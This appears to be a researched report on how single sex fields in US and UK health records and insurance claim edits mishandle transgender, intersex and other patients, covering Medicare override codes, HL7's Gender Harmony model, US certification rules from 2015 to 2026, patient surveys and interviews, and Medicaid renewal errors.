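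State programmes have adopted Medicare's overrides at different speeds. Colorado's Medicaid programme began accepting KX and code 45 for these conflicts on 29 June 2022, more than 12 years after Medicare did, according to XIFIN's *Medicaid Colorado* (2022), a billing company's summary of a state bulletin. The state already recognised that many procedures restricted by sex assigned at birth remain medically necessary after a person legally changes gender. But until that date, its software could not take this into account when a claim first arrived, so the state had to reprocess the claims to get them past the edit.

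### When the table is wrong

A sex edit can also give the wrong result because its table contains the wrong restriction. Nevada Medicaid announced in *Gender Restrictions Updated for Certain ICD-10 Diagnosis Codes and Procedure Code 58300* (2021) that it had added restrictions to some diagnosis codes and removed them from others. Some claims had wrongly failed the gender check, and others had wrongly passed.

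Nevada removed the gender restriction on procedure code 58300, which covers inserting an intrauterine device (a contraceptive placed in the womb), and backdated the change to October 2019. It promised to reprocess claims that the system had wrongly denied up to 20 October 2021, so some clinics could have waited about two years for a correct decision. Reprocessing did not guarantee payment, because a claim still had to pass all the system's other checks.

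The fault behind these wrong denials was in a table that the clinics did not control, so a claim could be denied even when the clinic had recorded the patient's sex and the procedure correctly. One wrong line in such a table affects every claim with that code, but a central table is also easier to repair. Once Nevada had found the fault, it could correct the rule and reprocess the affected claims without asking each clinic to appeal.

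The notice doesn't give the number of affected claims. In it, Nevada promises to reprocess only claims that the system denied in error, not those it wrongly paid. The state said it was changing the diagnosis restrictions to match CMS guidelines. CMS's sex-conflict edit has since lost its code lists, so a state that still checks sex now has to maintain its own table or get one from another source.

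### Ten million preventive claims

*Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) has some of the best figures on how often American insurers deny routine care. It analyzes 10.3 million claims from 2017 to 2020 for seven types of preventive care, which insurers generally have to cover at no charge to the patient. The claims were for about 1.5 million adults with private insurance through an employer or the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces.

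Insurers denied 1.34% of the preventive care claims. The most common reason, at 0.67% of the total, was that the plan did not cover the service for that patient or diagnosis. Billing errors accounted for another 0.51%, and most of the rest involved lapsed coverage or another insurer. The study's summary table calculates these rates from 2.5 million visits, although the text describes them as shares of claims. The overall rate is low compared with the 17.3% average the study cites for one common type of marketplace plan, but that average is not limited to preventive care.

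Doctors resubmitted only 32.4% of denied claims. Some of the bill remained unpaid in almost 93% of denials, and the unpaid amount averaged $1,395, with a median of $385. Hoagland and colleagues presume that patients owed these amounts, but note that doctors may have written some off. Patients with household incomes below $30,000 faced denials about twice as often as those with at least $100,000. After adjusting for factors such as location, insurer and type of service, the lower-income patients still had 43% higher odds of a denial.

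These results show that denied claims often go uncorrected. This matters for override codes because a clinic that forgets KX must resubmit the claim before the code can help. The study groups denials into broad categories and does not report denial rates by sex, so it does not show how often a sex conflict was the problem. Hoagland and colleagues' billing error category includes claims without the right modifier codes as well as false entries, so it might well include claims denied for lacking KX.

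The sample is also poorly suited to finding sex conflicts. The seven services include contraceptive care and breast cancer screening but not cervical screening. The patient is recorded as female or male for every visit, whereas race or ethnicity is missing for 29%. Patients recorded as male account for 21,994 of the 591,143 visits for contraceptive care. Some of them may be transgender men, but other men also receive contraceptive services, and a few of the entries may be mistakes. The number of visits doesn't show which explanations apply.

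An overall denial rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose one visit in 1,000 involved a service that conflicted with the patient's recorded sex, and insurers denied half of these visits. A sample of this size would then contain about 1,250 such denials. Eliminating them all would lower the overall rate only from 1.34% to 1.29%.

A better study would use the original reason codes. Counting reasons 7 and 10 would show how often insurers reported a sex conflict, and linking those claims to later submissions would show how many were eventually paid. The data that Hoagland and colleagues used includes stated reasons for denial, so a researcher with access could probably make a first estimate. They would also need the medical records to find out whether the denials were justified.

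### What denial records leave out

A denial under reason 7 shows that a rule fired, which could be because of a mistyped sex, a wrong procedure code, a mistake in the table, or a man who needed a pelvic examination. Anyone who treats the denial as ground truth counts all four as billing errors. This is a particular risk when developers train a model on past denials.

Some failed claims may never appear as denials. For example, when the Medicare Code Editor finds an age conflict, the contractor returns the claim to the hospital as improperly completed. A dataset of only paid and denied claims could miss the return. If the hospital changes an entry and resubmits the claim, the dataset might show only a single paid claim.

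Claims data also excludes care that did not happen. If a man avoids a pelvic examination because his insurer denied the last one, there is no second claim to count. Denials could then fall because the check has discouraged patients, which would look the same as an improvement in billing. A fall in denials after an insurer introduces an override is also ambiguous unless researchers know whether more patients are getting the care.

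Corrected claims are also hard to interpret. Suppose an insurer rejects two claims for pelvic examinations because the patient's sex is recorded as M, then pays both after the clinic changes the M to F. One patient is a woman whose sex a clerk had mistyped. The other is a transgender man whose correct entry the clinic changed to get the claim paid. The claims data shows the same correction for both, so an analyst who counted successful corrections would conclude that the check had caught two errors, when it had caught only one and led the clinic to introduce another.

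These gaps bias the numbers in different directions. Treating every sex-conflict denial as wrongful would exaggerate the harm, because some denials identify real mistakes, but counting only denials would understate it by leaving out returned claims, altered claims and avoided care.

### The errors that sex edits catch

Sex edits can catch real errors. A clerk may bill a mother's delivery under her husband's insurance number, or a wrong digit may turn one diagnosis into another. A sex check would also have flagged the records in which the faulty conversion table assigned women a diagnosis of a disorder of the male genital organs. Such mistakes can lead to the wrong payment and may leave false information in a patient's history.

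It is much less clear how many such errors the edits catch. CMS's 2009 instruction reports a growing number of denials but gives no figures. IMO Health, which has a commercial interest in the content it sells, also gives none to support its belief in the edits' value. Wrong claims can cost Medicare money, so CMS's decision to drop the inpatient edit is some evidence against its usefulness, but the evidence is weak without the agency's reasons or an estimate of the errors that now get through.

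Whether an edit is worthwhile depends on what share of the claims it flags are really wrong, and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A low error rate among all claims does not settle this, because most claims never conflict with the patient's sex. Among those that do, claims with typing errors could outnumber valid claims for transgender and intersex patients, or the reverse. The proportion could also vary between hospitals, so an edit that is useful at one could mostly stop valid claims at another.

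Hospital staff usually check the medical record to resolve a returned claim, so they could have noted whether the sex, the diagnosis or the procedure was wrong, or whether all three were right. Medicare already accepts a standard remark explaining why a hospital could not specify the left or right side of the body. A similar remark for sex conflicts, indicating whether an entry was wrong or all were correct, would have let CMS count both kinds of case.

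## The division of the single sex field in health records, and its partial reversal

Many hospitals have used the M or F entered at registration for insurance claims, laboratory ranges and screening reminders. HL7, whose standards had helped spread this "administrative gender" field, concluded that nobody could be sure what it meant. Its Gender Harmony project published a model in 2021 and a fuller guide in 2023 that split the field into several. American regulators required software to support much of the model, then withdrew most of the requirement in March 2025.

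### What the letter does to a blood test

A laboratory usually judges a result against a reference range, which typically covers the middle 95% of results from healthy people. If the range differs between men and women, the laboratory keeps two and uses the recorded sex to choose between them. For some tests, the recorded sex also changes the result.

One of these is a common test of how fast the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories estimate the speed from creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. Many American laboratories use an equation that CKD-EPI, a research group, published in 2021. For a creatinine level C above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it simplifies to:

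- Recorded male: 142 × (C / 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age
- Recorded female: 142 × (C / 0.7)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age × 1.012

Suppose a 40-year-old has a creatinine level of 1.2. The kidney function estimate is 78 if the record has an M and 59 if it has an F. Doctors can diagnose chronic kidney disease when the estimate stays below 60 for three months, so whether this patient is diagnosed could depend only on the sex in the record.

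At the same blood creatinine level, the equation gives women a lower estimate of kidney function than men, because women have less muscle on average and so produce less creatinine. Testosterone builds muscle, so a transgender man who has taken it for years may be closer to the men in the equation's data, while one who started last month is probably closer to the women. A laboratory that knows only sex at birth and gender identity cannot tell these two patients apart.

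### Five elements in place of one

HL7 defines five elements. A person can have zero or more entries for each, and each entry can include the dates when it applies.

| Element | What it records | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | The person's own sense of their gender | Male, female, nonbinary and unknown at a minimum; local lists can add more |
| Sex parameter for clinical use | Which settings or reference ranges to apply | Female-typical, male-typical, specified, unknown |
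| Recorded sex or gender | What a document or an existing field gives | Whatever the document's issuer allows |
| Name to use | What to call the person | Free text |
| Pronouns | How to refer to the person | An example list, such as he, she and they, which local lists can replace |

Only the patient can supply their gender identity. If the patient is a baby or cannot communicate, staff can enter "unknown". A patient with two gender identities can have two entries with overlapping dates.

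The clinical parameter has to be based on something observable, such as an inventory of organs, a recent hormone test or a genetic test. HL7 prefers that the entry link to the evidence, so that a doctor can see, for example, that a patient counts as male because of hormone levels. "Specified" is for patients who fit neither typical setting, and an attached comment or test result can explain what to do instead. It works like a residual category, except that the entry can include why the named values did not fit.

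The "Recorded sex or gender" element stores the original value together with its source. If a hospital copies the sex from a Russian identity card, it can store the Cyrillic letter, the name of the field on the card and the authority that issued it. A reader who finds an X from a driving licence can look up what X means in the place that issued the licence. HL7 also recommends this element for exchanging data from an old hospital field labelled "sex" that has collected both sex and gender over the years, although the element can't recover which of the two a clerk meant in an old entry.

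### One patient, three destinations

Suppose a 40-year-old transgender man in the United States has taken testosterone for several years and still has a uterus and cervix. His insurer lists him as M. His record gives his gender identity as male, and staff use his chosen name and pronouns.

His doctor orders the kidney test and sets its clinical parameter to male-typical, with a link to his latest testosterone result. The laboratory uses the male equation and reports 78. If he had started testosterone only last month, the doctor might have chosen female-typical, and the laboratory would have reported 59 from the same blood sample.

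HL7 describes a transgender man early in transition who needs a pelvic scan. On some imaging equipment, the operator must select M or F to finish the setup, and this patient needs the female-typical setup. The doctor marks the order for this scan "female-typical" and links that entry to the record of his organs.

The clinic puts the M on the insurance claim. The model would store that letter as recorded sex and list the insurer's file as its source, but the claim has room only for the letter itself. If the insurer's software treats the scan as a procedure for women, the clinic may still need one of Medicare's override codes.

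If the hospital could record only one value of the clinical parameter for him, the setting would be wrong for either the kidney test or the scan. HL7 therefore lets each order have its own value, which overrides any default set for the patient as a whole. Old results can also still be interpreted correctly, because a test from before he took testosterone keeps the value that was right at the time.

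The arrangement can help patients who are not transgender. HL7 gives the example of a patient with polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal condition. Her blood test order can carry a warning so that the laboratory does not reject her unusual hormone levels as invalid.

HL7 leaves the rules for choosing the parameter to hospitals and the systems that receive the orders, and it expects some software to work out the value automatically from the record. A receiving system that accepts only one value also needs a local rule for reducing several entries to one. HL7 expects differing parameters to be especially common while only some systems have been upgraded. Someone still has to decide which group a patient most resembles, and the laboratory may have no data on similar patients.

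### The American rules, 2015 to 2026

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals that don't use certified software can lose some Medicare money, so ONC's criteria affect what most records contain.

ONC's 2015 criteria required software to have fields for gender identity and sexual orientation as well as sex. Sex could be M, F or unknown. The gender identity list had separate entries for male and for transgender male, so a transgender man could accurately choose either, and his choice determined which group a researcher would count him in. ONC originally called the sex item in its standard list of exchangeable data "Sex (Assigned at Birth)". According to HL7, ONC shortened this to "Sex" after acknowledging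 that the entries also included administrative sex from forms and the sex that laboratories needed.

The next big change was the HTI-1 rule, which ONC (2024) published in January 2024. ONC's fact sheet *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2023) explains that the "demographics" criterion got a longer name because it now covered more than demographics. The new text, in ONC's *Patient demographics and observations* (2024), required software to let users record the clinical parameter, a name to use and pronouns, alongside gender identity and a field still called "sex". These fields cover most of Gender Harmony but leave out recorded sex or gender, which includes details of who issued the value and when.

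These requirements applied to software, and ONC stated that clinics did not have to record a clinical parameter, a name to use or pronouns, and that patients did not have to disclose them. Developers had until 1 January 2026 to update their products. After a government shutdown made ONC's testing tools unavailable for six weeks, ONC's *Certification Criteria Compliance Dates Enforcement Discretion Notice* (2025) in effect extended the deadline to the end of February.

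Most of the new fields had become optional by 20 January 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14168. The order made it federal policy to recognise two sexes, male and female, and told agencies to remove forms and policies that promote what it called gender ideology. On 21 March ONC announced that it would not act against certifiers who approved software without fields for gender identity, sexual orientation, sex parameter for clinical use, name to use or pronouns. The software needed only codes for female and male to record sex.

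Developers who had built the new fields could still keep them after the notice, and hospitals could go on using them. The notice included no rule for choosing between female and male, so the remaining field can still mix several facts. The order was meant to produce a record of biological sex, but limiting the field to two codes cannot ensure that the code describes biology.

ONC's notice was to last twelve months or until HHS changed the regulations. HHS proposed to change them in December 2025 in a rule called HTI-5, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ASTP/ONC, 2025). It had sections on patient demographics and on version 3.1 of the standard data list. According to AHIMA (2025), the association of American health records professionals, version 3.1 would remove or update the items for sex, sexual orientation and gender identity to comply with the executive order. The proposal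 would also have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria.

HHS has finalised HTI-5 in much reduced form. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 intact. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the congressional audit office, gives the publication date as 28 October 2026 and the main effective date as 28 December.

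HTI-5's effect on the sex fields is less clear. The contents of the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), no longer include a section on patient demographics or on version 3.1. HHS may have dropped those changes, postponed them or made them separately. By its own terms, the March 2025 notice expired seven months before the final rule appeared. ONC's guidance on the criterion, however, says that developers need not demonstrate the fields and gives no end date for this exemption.

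HTI-1 had required certified software to show doctors details of a predictive tool's training data and of how the developer had checked the tool on different demographic groups. Pennic reports that HTI-5 also removes this requirement, so doctors will be less able to find out whether a risk score was trained on birth sex, administrative sex or a mixture of the two.

### England's single marker

England did not adopt a federal-style list of new fields for its GP registers. The cervical screening programme uses one marker, and much of the debate in England has been about whether patients should be able to change it.

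At the start of 2025, a patient could ask to change the marker without changing their legal sex. The NHS then issued a new NHS number and moved the patient's medical history to a new record. This gave the patient a record that matched how they lived, but anyone comparing records over time could lose the link between the old and new numbers.

In March 2025, the sociologist Alice Sullivan published a review for the UK government of how public bodies collect data on sex and gender. She recommended that they collect biological sex by default and ask about gender identity in a separate question if they need it. She also called on the NHS to stop changing markers and issuing new numbers because of the risks to patients' care and children's safeguarding. The health secretary, Wes Streeting, responded by halting new numbers for patients under 18.

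In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex. The ruling concerned equality law and did not set rules for what GPs record. NHS England's ward guidance of October 2026 relies on sex assigned at birth, while the screening leaflet revised two months earlier still describes invitations based on the GP's register. A transgender man whose GP record lists him as male can therefore be treated as female when he is given a hospital bed and as male when cervical screening invitations are sent. Sullivan's recommendation would remove that mismatch if the NHS could establish the birth sex of everyone whose sex marker has already changed.

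### How often anyone filled in the fields

A gender identity field is of little use if left empty, and in one 2020 cohort of 49,314 American patients, 76% had no gender identity recorded. The cohort predates HTI-1, so the figure covers only the older fields and does not show how doctors used the clinical parameter.

With this many blanks, software can misclassify many patients. If 1% of these patients were transgender and staff recorded their identities as often as everyone else's, about 118 transgender patients would have an entry and 375 would not. A program that made the closed-world assumption, treating a blank as "not transgender", would be wrong about roughly three-quarters of them. In practice the blanks are unlikely to be random. A clinic for transgender patients will probably ask everyone, while an emergency department may ask hardly anybody, and patients who expect poor treatment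 have a reason not to answer.

The same study also looked for illogical combinations of entries, such as a patient recorded as male at birth and as a transgender man. It found nine patients with such combinations. When researchers read their notes, they found that three were transgender and six were not.

So the mismatches were mostly mistakes, which is a point in favour of better data entry, but a weak one, because with only nine cases the true share of transgender patients among such records could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. The search also found only entries that contradicted each other, so it would have missed a transgender patient whose identity field was blank, or one whose entries were consistent but gave the laboratory the wrong range.

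The nine records show the risk of correcting conflicts automatically. A program that assumed every such patient was transgender would have been wrong about six of them. One that assumed a typing error and reset the gender identity to match would have erased the record that the other three were transgender. A person can review nine charts quickly, but the work would take much longer if most patients had entries in all the new fields and the number of conflicts grew accordingly.

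None of this shows whether separate fields make care safer. A hospital could count misread laboratory results before and after it introduced the clinical parameter, but over the same period staff had training, more patients may have been willing to disclose, and Medicare dropped its inpatient sex check in October 2024. The reversal doesn't isolate the effect of separate fields either. If hospitals recorded fewer gender identities after January 2025, it could be because software dropped the question, staff stopped asking it, or patients had become afraid to answer.

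The before-and-after record is good evidence of what regulators required and, where someone has counted, of what staff entered. Without a control group, it is weaker evidence of how the change affected errors. Because hospitals install updates at different times, a researcher could compare the change in errors at hospitals that switched on the parameter early with the change over the same months at similar hospitals that had not. The comparison would need many hospitals, because few patients at any one hospital need a parameter that differs from their recorded sex.

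### How many fields a record needs

HL7 argues that the fields should be separate because sex and gender both influence health and are not interchangeable. The kidney test supports this argument because the doctor needs to know about testosterone, the receptionist needs a name and the insurer needs whatever is in its own file, and one letter cannot supply all three for every patient.

Supporters of a single reliable record of biological sex can reply that the most common uses do not need so much detail. Screening depends mainly on which organs a person has, and sex at birth predicts those well for most people. Sex at birth also rarely needs updating, and a compulsory field has few blanks. If the man who needs a smear had a permanent F in a field for birth sex, the NHS would invite him automatically. Statisticians could also compare one year with another without wondering how many people had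 changed their marker.

This is a strong argument for collecting birth sex but a weaker one for collecting nothing else. Sullivan herself accepted a separate question on gender identity. A permanent F would still give the man a kidney estimate of 59, and HL7 warns that sex assigned at birth may not reflect an adult's current clinical characteristics. It adds that the value in a medical system may not match the birth certificate, because of how staff collected it. Relabelling today's M and F would therefore not produce a reliable record of biological sex. Staff would have to ask patients again or check documents, and some patients would object to either.

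Another objection is that each new field adds a chance for error. When a hospital moves to the new model, a programmer has to decide where the old M goes. Copying it into both gender identity and the clinical parameter would fill those fields with information that nobody had collected. HL7 advises treating such a value as recorded sex and leaving the other fields empty. This keeps the record accurate, but the empty fields make it less useful.

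A sex field can need conversion even when it keeps its two values. ONC's *170.314(c)(4) CQM Filter HTI-1 update*, a query about software that selects patients for quality measures, concerns the move from HL7's codes for sex to those of SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary. When F, an administrative entry, becomes "Female (finding)", a code from a vocabulary of clinical findings, a later user may take it for something a doctor observed.

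Loss of privacy is the hardest drawback to reduce. A scan order that pairs an M with a female-typical parameter suggests to the scheduler, the radiographer and perhaps an outside imaging company that the patient is transgender or intersex, which an M alone would not. HL7 acknowledged that exposing this kind of information can do harm and called privacy vitally important, but left it outside the guide's scope. Its other standards include a tag for data that is sensitive because of gender, which a hospital could use to restrict access.

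A hospital can limit the exposure by sending each department only the information it needs. The laboratory can estimate kidney function from "male-typical" without seeing a gender identity, and in many cases without seeing the administrative M or F. Limiting what the department doing the scan learns is harder, because it will usually see the patient's name and the reason for the order. Going back to one fixed field would not solve the problem for him, since an F beside a man's name and photograph would reveal as much to everyone who opened his record.

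## What patients and clinic staff report

Interviews show that some American clinics change a patient's recorded sex to get an insurance claim paid, but not how often this happens. Researchers have to ask people because insurance records cannot show that staff changed an M to an F before sending a claim, or that a patient stayed away from a clinic.

### The U.S. Trans Survey

The largest survey on the subject is the 2022 U.S. Trans Survey, an anonymous online questionnaire with 92,329 respondents. *Health and Wellbeing* (Rastogi, Menard and colleagues, 2025) gives the health results for the 84,170 adult respondents. An advocacy group ran the survey and recruited by open invitation, not by random sampling. The researchers weighted the answers by age, race, education and region, but people with bad experiences may have been more willing to spend an hour on the questions, and weighting cannot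 correct for that.

| What the insurer did in the past year | 2015 | 2022 | People who answered in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied gender-specific care because the respondent was transgender | 13% | 5% | 25,899 |
| Denied routine care because the respondent was transgender | 7% | 3% | 40,126 |
| Would not change the recorded gender | No separate figure | 16% | 19,291 |
| Would not change the recorded name | No separate figure | 12% | 20,326 |

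The summary of the 2022 report gives 12% as the share of requests to change a gender marker that were refused, but the detailed results give that figure for name changes and 16% for gender markers. The 2015 survey combined the two, and 17% of people who asked for either change had a request refused, so it is unclear whether refusals to change gender markers have become less common.

Each percentage covers only the people to whom the question applied. The 5% is a share of the 25,899 people who answered about gender-specific care, so it represents roughly 1,300 people, or about 1.5% of the adult respondents. Both numbers are approximate because the responses are weighted. The 5% is also a share of people rather than claims, so someone who had one of ten claims denied counts the same as someone who had all ten denied. It therefore can't be compared with the 1.34% of preventive claims that insurers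 denied in the study by Hoagland and colleagues.

The fall from 13% to 5% is encouraging but hard to explain. The two surveys reached different people, and insurers may have dropped some of their sex checks between the surveys. Clinics may also have become better at getting claims past the checks, which would reduce the denials patients report even if the rules had stayed the same.

Respondents usually can't tell whether software or a person turned them down. *The Report of the 2015 U.S. Transgender Survey* (James, Herman and colleagues, 2016) quotes a man who had his insurer list him as male while he was at college. The insurer then denied him a routine cervical smear and a gynaecological prescription. A claim edit, which only compares the recorded sex with the other codes on the claim, would produce this result, but so would an employee applying a coverage rule, and the patient sees only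 the refusal. One survey question covers denials "because I am trans", but a claim edit doesn't check whether a patient is trans. Some respondents will have reported a denial like this man's as discrimination, while others may have taken it for a billing mistake and left it out.

If an insurer refuses to change a transgender man's gender marker from F, his cervical smear does not conflict with the marker. Some men may therefore have avoided a denial only because their insurer refused to correct their record.

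### Care that patients avoid

In the 2022 survey, 24% of respondents had avoided seeing a healthcare provider at some point in the past year because they expected to be disrespected or mistreated as a transgender person. Among transgender men, the figure was 32%. But the question covers every kind of mistreatment, and the survey does not show how many people stayed away because of what was in their records.

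Interviews can show how the sex listed in a record affected an individual patient. Thompson (2016), in *Patient Perspectives on Gender Identity Data Collection in Electronic Health Records*, held focus groups with 30 transgender and gender-nonconforming people in Chicago. One man, who had been legally male for years, went to a walk-in clinic with a cold. Staff told him that his insurer must have made a clerical error, because it listed him as female. This made him so anxious that he said he would never use that type of clinic again. Another man said his employer fired him after its human resources department received an insurance invoice for his cervical smear. A claims file might not show anything unusual about either visit.

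Patients can also miss care without choosing to. *Towards Best-Practice Healthcare for Transgender Patients*, a 2025 audit of UK general practice, examined the records of patients who had changed their gender marker. Fewer than a fifth of the records had appropriate reminders for the screening that automatic invitations would miss.

### Patients who read their own records

American patients can now read much of their medical record online. *Experiences of Transgender People Reviewing Their Electronic Health Records, a Qualitative Study* (Alpert, Mehringer and colleagues, 2022) reports on what 30 transgender adults, ten of them clinicians, found in theirs. A 22-year-old man said the laboratory had him listed as female, so his results were always "a little bit off", which frightened him. Because the normal ranges were those for women, he couldn't tell whether the results flagged as abnormal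 meant anything.

Changing his F to M might not correct every reference range. *Approach to Interpreting Common Laboratory Pathology Tests in Transgender Individuals* recommends using the range for a patient's affirmed gender for most tests once hormone treatment has begun. For tests that depend on the size of an organ, such as troponin, which indicates heart damage, it recommends the range for the sex presumed at birth. If developers use abnormal flags as inputs to a risk model, false flags may also cause the model to treat a healthy man as someone whose blood results are persistently abnormal.

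A nonbinary participant found an alert in their chart that read "transgender patient, FTM", meaning female-to-male. When they objected, they learned that the only options were FTM and MTF. Another participant, who had legally changed their name, picked up a prescription from a new clinician and found their old name on it. The clinician had never known them by that name, so it must have come from another system.

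Even correct information doesn't help if staff overlook it. At one cancer centre, a pop-up told staff when a patient's recorded sex and gender differed. A nurse closed it without reading it and asked for a pregnancy test for a transgender woman.

### Changing the sex to get a claim paid

The pop-up story comes from Gold, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity Data in Oncology*. They interviewed 62 clinicians, administrators and other staff at 23 American cancer centres in 2022 and 2023. They chose the centres for variety, although 14 were academic and only one was rural. The study was mainly about why centres fail to collect data on sexual orientation and gender identity, and billing problems were one theme in the interviews.

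Interviewees said that transgender patients were denied pelvic ultrasounds and mammograms, which often led to long appeals. One reported that imaging was refused on the grounds that ovarian cancer "isn't a valid diagnosis in a man". This person spent a lot of time on the phone arguing that the team had ordered the right scan.

Another interviewee described a workaround. The centre's billing software took the patient's sex from the general record and did not allow some procedures if the legal sex was male, so staff had to change the legal sex temporarily to complete the billing. Gold and colleagues write that clinicians sometimes had to do this before insurance would cover necessary imaging and treatment. A clinician in Alpert and colleagues' study said the same about cervical smears, and worried about the effect on a patient who opened the record and saw the change.

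Two separate studies have found the practice, so it is probably not limited to one hospital. But neither study counted how often it happens, and people who agree to be interviewed about gender data may have seen more of these cases than most clinic staff.

Clinics also change other fields. *I just felt supported* (Ingraham, Fox and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 34 transgender and nonbinary patients of family planning clinics. Patients said that clinics billed some services according to sex assigned at birth, and that insurers often flagged the claims as errors. Avery, a transgender woman, had to phone her insurer to explain. Her clinic then replaced the diagnosis of gender identity disorder with another code, and the insurer paid. The claims data might show a denial followed by a payment, but not the phone call or why the diagnosis changed.

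Some patients leave wrong entries in their records. Sidhu, Anger and colleagues interviewed 21 genderqueer and nonbinary patients for *I don't like fitting a box, except the box I am* (2026). Three put up with incorrect descriptions of their gender, and one with inaccurate diagnosis codes, to keep their insurance coverage or their access to clinicians.

These accounts are much weaker evidence about why an insurer refused to pay. One woman in Thompson's focus groups changed her marker to female, and her public insurance stopped covering her oestrogen. She paid $225 for a vial. Another woman let her state identity card expire while she was seriously ill, and the state re-registered her as male because she could not produce the paperwork again. Her insurance then stopped covering her hormones too. A rule that allows oestrogen only for women would explain the second case but not the first. Several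 participants said that a public plan in Chicago, apparently to prevent fraud, stopped covering a patient's transgender-related care after a change of name or gender marker until the patient appealed successfully. Finding out what happened in each case would require the insurers' rules and reason codes.

### What the change does to later data

When a clinic corrects a denied claim, the denial may stay in the data, but if staff change the sex listed on the claim before sending it, there may be no denial to record.

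Suppose clinics are about to bill an insurer for 1,000 pelvic ultrasounds, 990 for women recorded as F and ten for transgender men recorded as M. Staff change the recorded sex to F for eight of the men before billing, and the insurer denies the claims for the other two under its rule. The insurer's data now contains 998 claims marked F and two marked M, so the rule seems to have affected only two patients, although it caused trouble for ten. If staff then change the last two to F and the insurer pays, the rule appears to have caught two typing errors.

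A model trained on these claims to predict denials would have no example of a paid pelvic ultrasound for a patient recorded as M. It could learn to treat the combination as a mistake, and testing it on claims from the same clinics would not expose the problem, because staff would have altered those too. A model that predicts who needs an ultrasound would count the eight men as women. This would hardly affect its predictions for 990 women, but it would remove most of what the model could have learned about men with a uterus or ovaries.

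Changing a diagnosis has a similar effect. Researchers often look for transgender patients by searching for diagnosis codes related to gender identity, and this search could miss Avery because her clinic replaced the code.

A researcher who linked all of one man's claims might notice the change, because most would have an M and one would have an F. But the F would look just like a clerk's mistake, and software that keeps each patient's most common value would remove it. The hospital's own record would show an M again once staff changed it back. If they forgot, the F would stay, and a laboratory or another clinic might copy it.

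The insurer has little reason to reconsider its rule, because it sees few conflicts and most of those end with a corrected claim. As clinic staff get better at avoiding denials, the insurer sees less evidence that the rule is wrong. Where an insurer accepts Medicare's override codes, clinics can leave the M on the claim, so the conflict stays visible.

Hospitals could measure the practice. Record systems commonly log who changed an entry and when, so an analyst could search for patients whose recorded sex changed shortly before a bill went out and changed back soon afterwards. Checking which procedures these patients were billed for would give a first estimate of how many claims depended on the change.

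### Intersex people and people with one name

There is much less evidence about intersex people, whose innate sex characteristics do not all fit the typical pattern for one sex. *A national study on the physical and mental health of intersex adults* notes that no existing population studies include questions about intersex diagnoses, so even the size of the group is uncertain.

For *The Needs of LGBTI People Regarding Health Care Structures* (2019), Lampalzer, Behrendt and colleagues spoke to an intersex man in Hamburg, Germany, who was told to pay for the testosterone he needed because he "was assigned female". The payer eventually understood and now reimburses him regularly. This is only one case, but it shows that the same kind of rule can affect people who are not transgender, and that a person who looks into the problem can sometimes correct it.

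People with a single name have a similar problem with forms that require two. The name fields accept free text, but making both compulsory assumes that everyone has a first and a last name. In *Name Issue*, Krishnamurthy (2023) asked colleagues at other universities how to admit a student with only one name. The university's system rejected an application with an empty first name. Entering "N/A" would have made "N/A" the student's first name, and the university prints the name in its system on degree certificates.

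A contributor to the Academia Stack Exchange thread *what should my name be on research articles* has only one name, Harshvardhan. His EU visa lists him as "Harshvardhan Harshvardhan", while US records list him as "FNU Harshvardhan" (FNU stands for "first name unknown"). A program that compared the two records could easily treat them as belonging to different people.

Companies that check identities include such workarounds in their instructions. FrankieOne's *Single Name Handling* tells customers to enter a single name as the family name and put a placeholder in the given-name field, because many of the databases FrankieOne consults require a family name. This gets the person through the check, but if a database stores the placeholder as an ordinary name, the record won't show that the person has only one name.

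## Inquiries and court rulings on public benefit and eligibility systems

There is no good count of the insurance claims wrongly stopped because of a sex field. However, regulators, courts and a public inquiry have estimated how many people were affected when other category fields in some government systems did not fit their circumstances. In two cases, the estimate was hundreds of thousands. The four systems below were mostly rule-based, so their failures did not depend on machine learning.

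### Medicaid renewals

American states regularly check whether people on Medicaid still qualify. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the federal government barred states from ending anyone's coverage, and enrolment grew from 71 million in February 2020 to 94 million in April 2023. The ban expired that spring, and states began to review everyone's eligibility.

The state first checks data it already holds, such as wage records, and automatically renews coverage if the data shows that a person still qualifies. Otherwise it sends a form, and people who don't return it lose their coverage. Federal rules require states to check each person's eligibility separately. CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter to state Medicaid directors, warned that some states were testing the whole household at once.

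One example in the letter is Maria, who is 35, and her four-year-old son John. Their household income is 200% of the federal poverty level. Their state's limit is 133% for adults and 210% for children, so the state can renew John's coverage immediately but needs more information about Maria. John should stay insured whether or not she returns her form. A system that tests the household as a unit cannot renew both of them automatically, so it sends one form for both and drops both if Maria doesn't return it.

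Maria and John share an income, so it made sense to measure income by household, but eligibility should have been decided for each person. More careful data entry would not have helped John, because the state already had his age and the household's income. Children were the most at risk of wrongly losing coverage because their income limits are generally higher than adults'. But an adult could also lose coverage because the state lacked a document from her husband.

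Nearly 500,000 people were due to regain coverage, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). Computer errors had affected coverage in 29 states and Washington, D.C. Lieb's *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half-million people after computer errors* (2023) gives some of the states' own estimates. Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated that more than 100,000 people might have lost coverage. New York counted about 70,000, including 41,000 children, while Massachusetts found about 4,800, none of them children.

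The total leaves out people who lost coverage through other faults. Texas told CMS that it assessed individuals' eligibility correctly, but Georgetown CCF's *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* notes that the state was automatically renewing almost no one and had already dropped at least 500,000 children from coverage.

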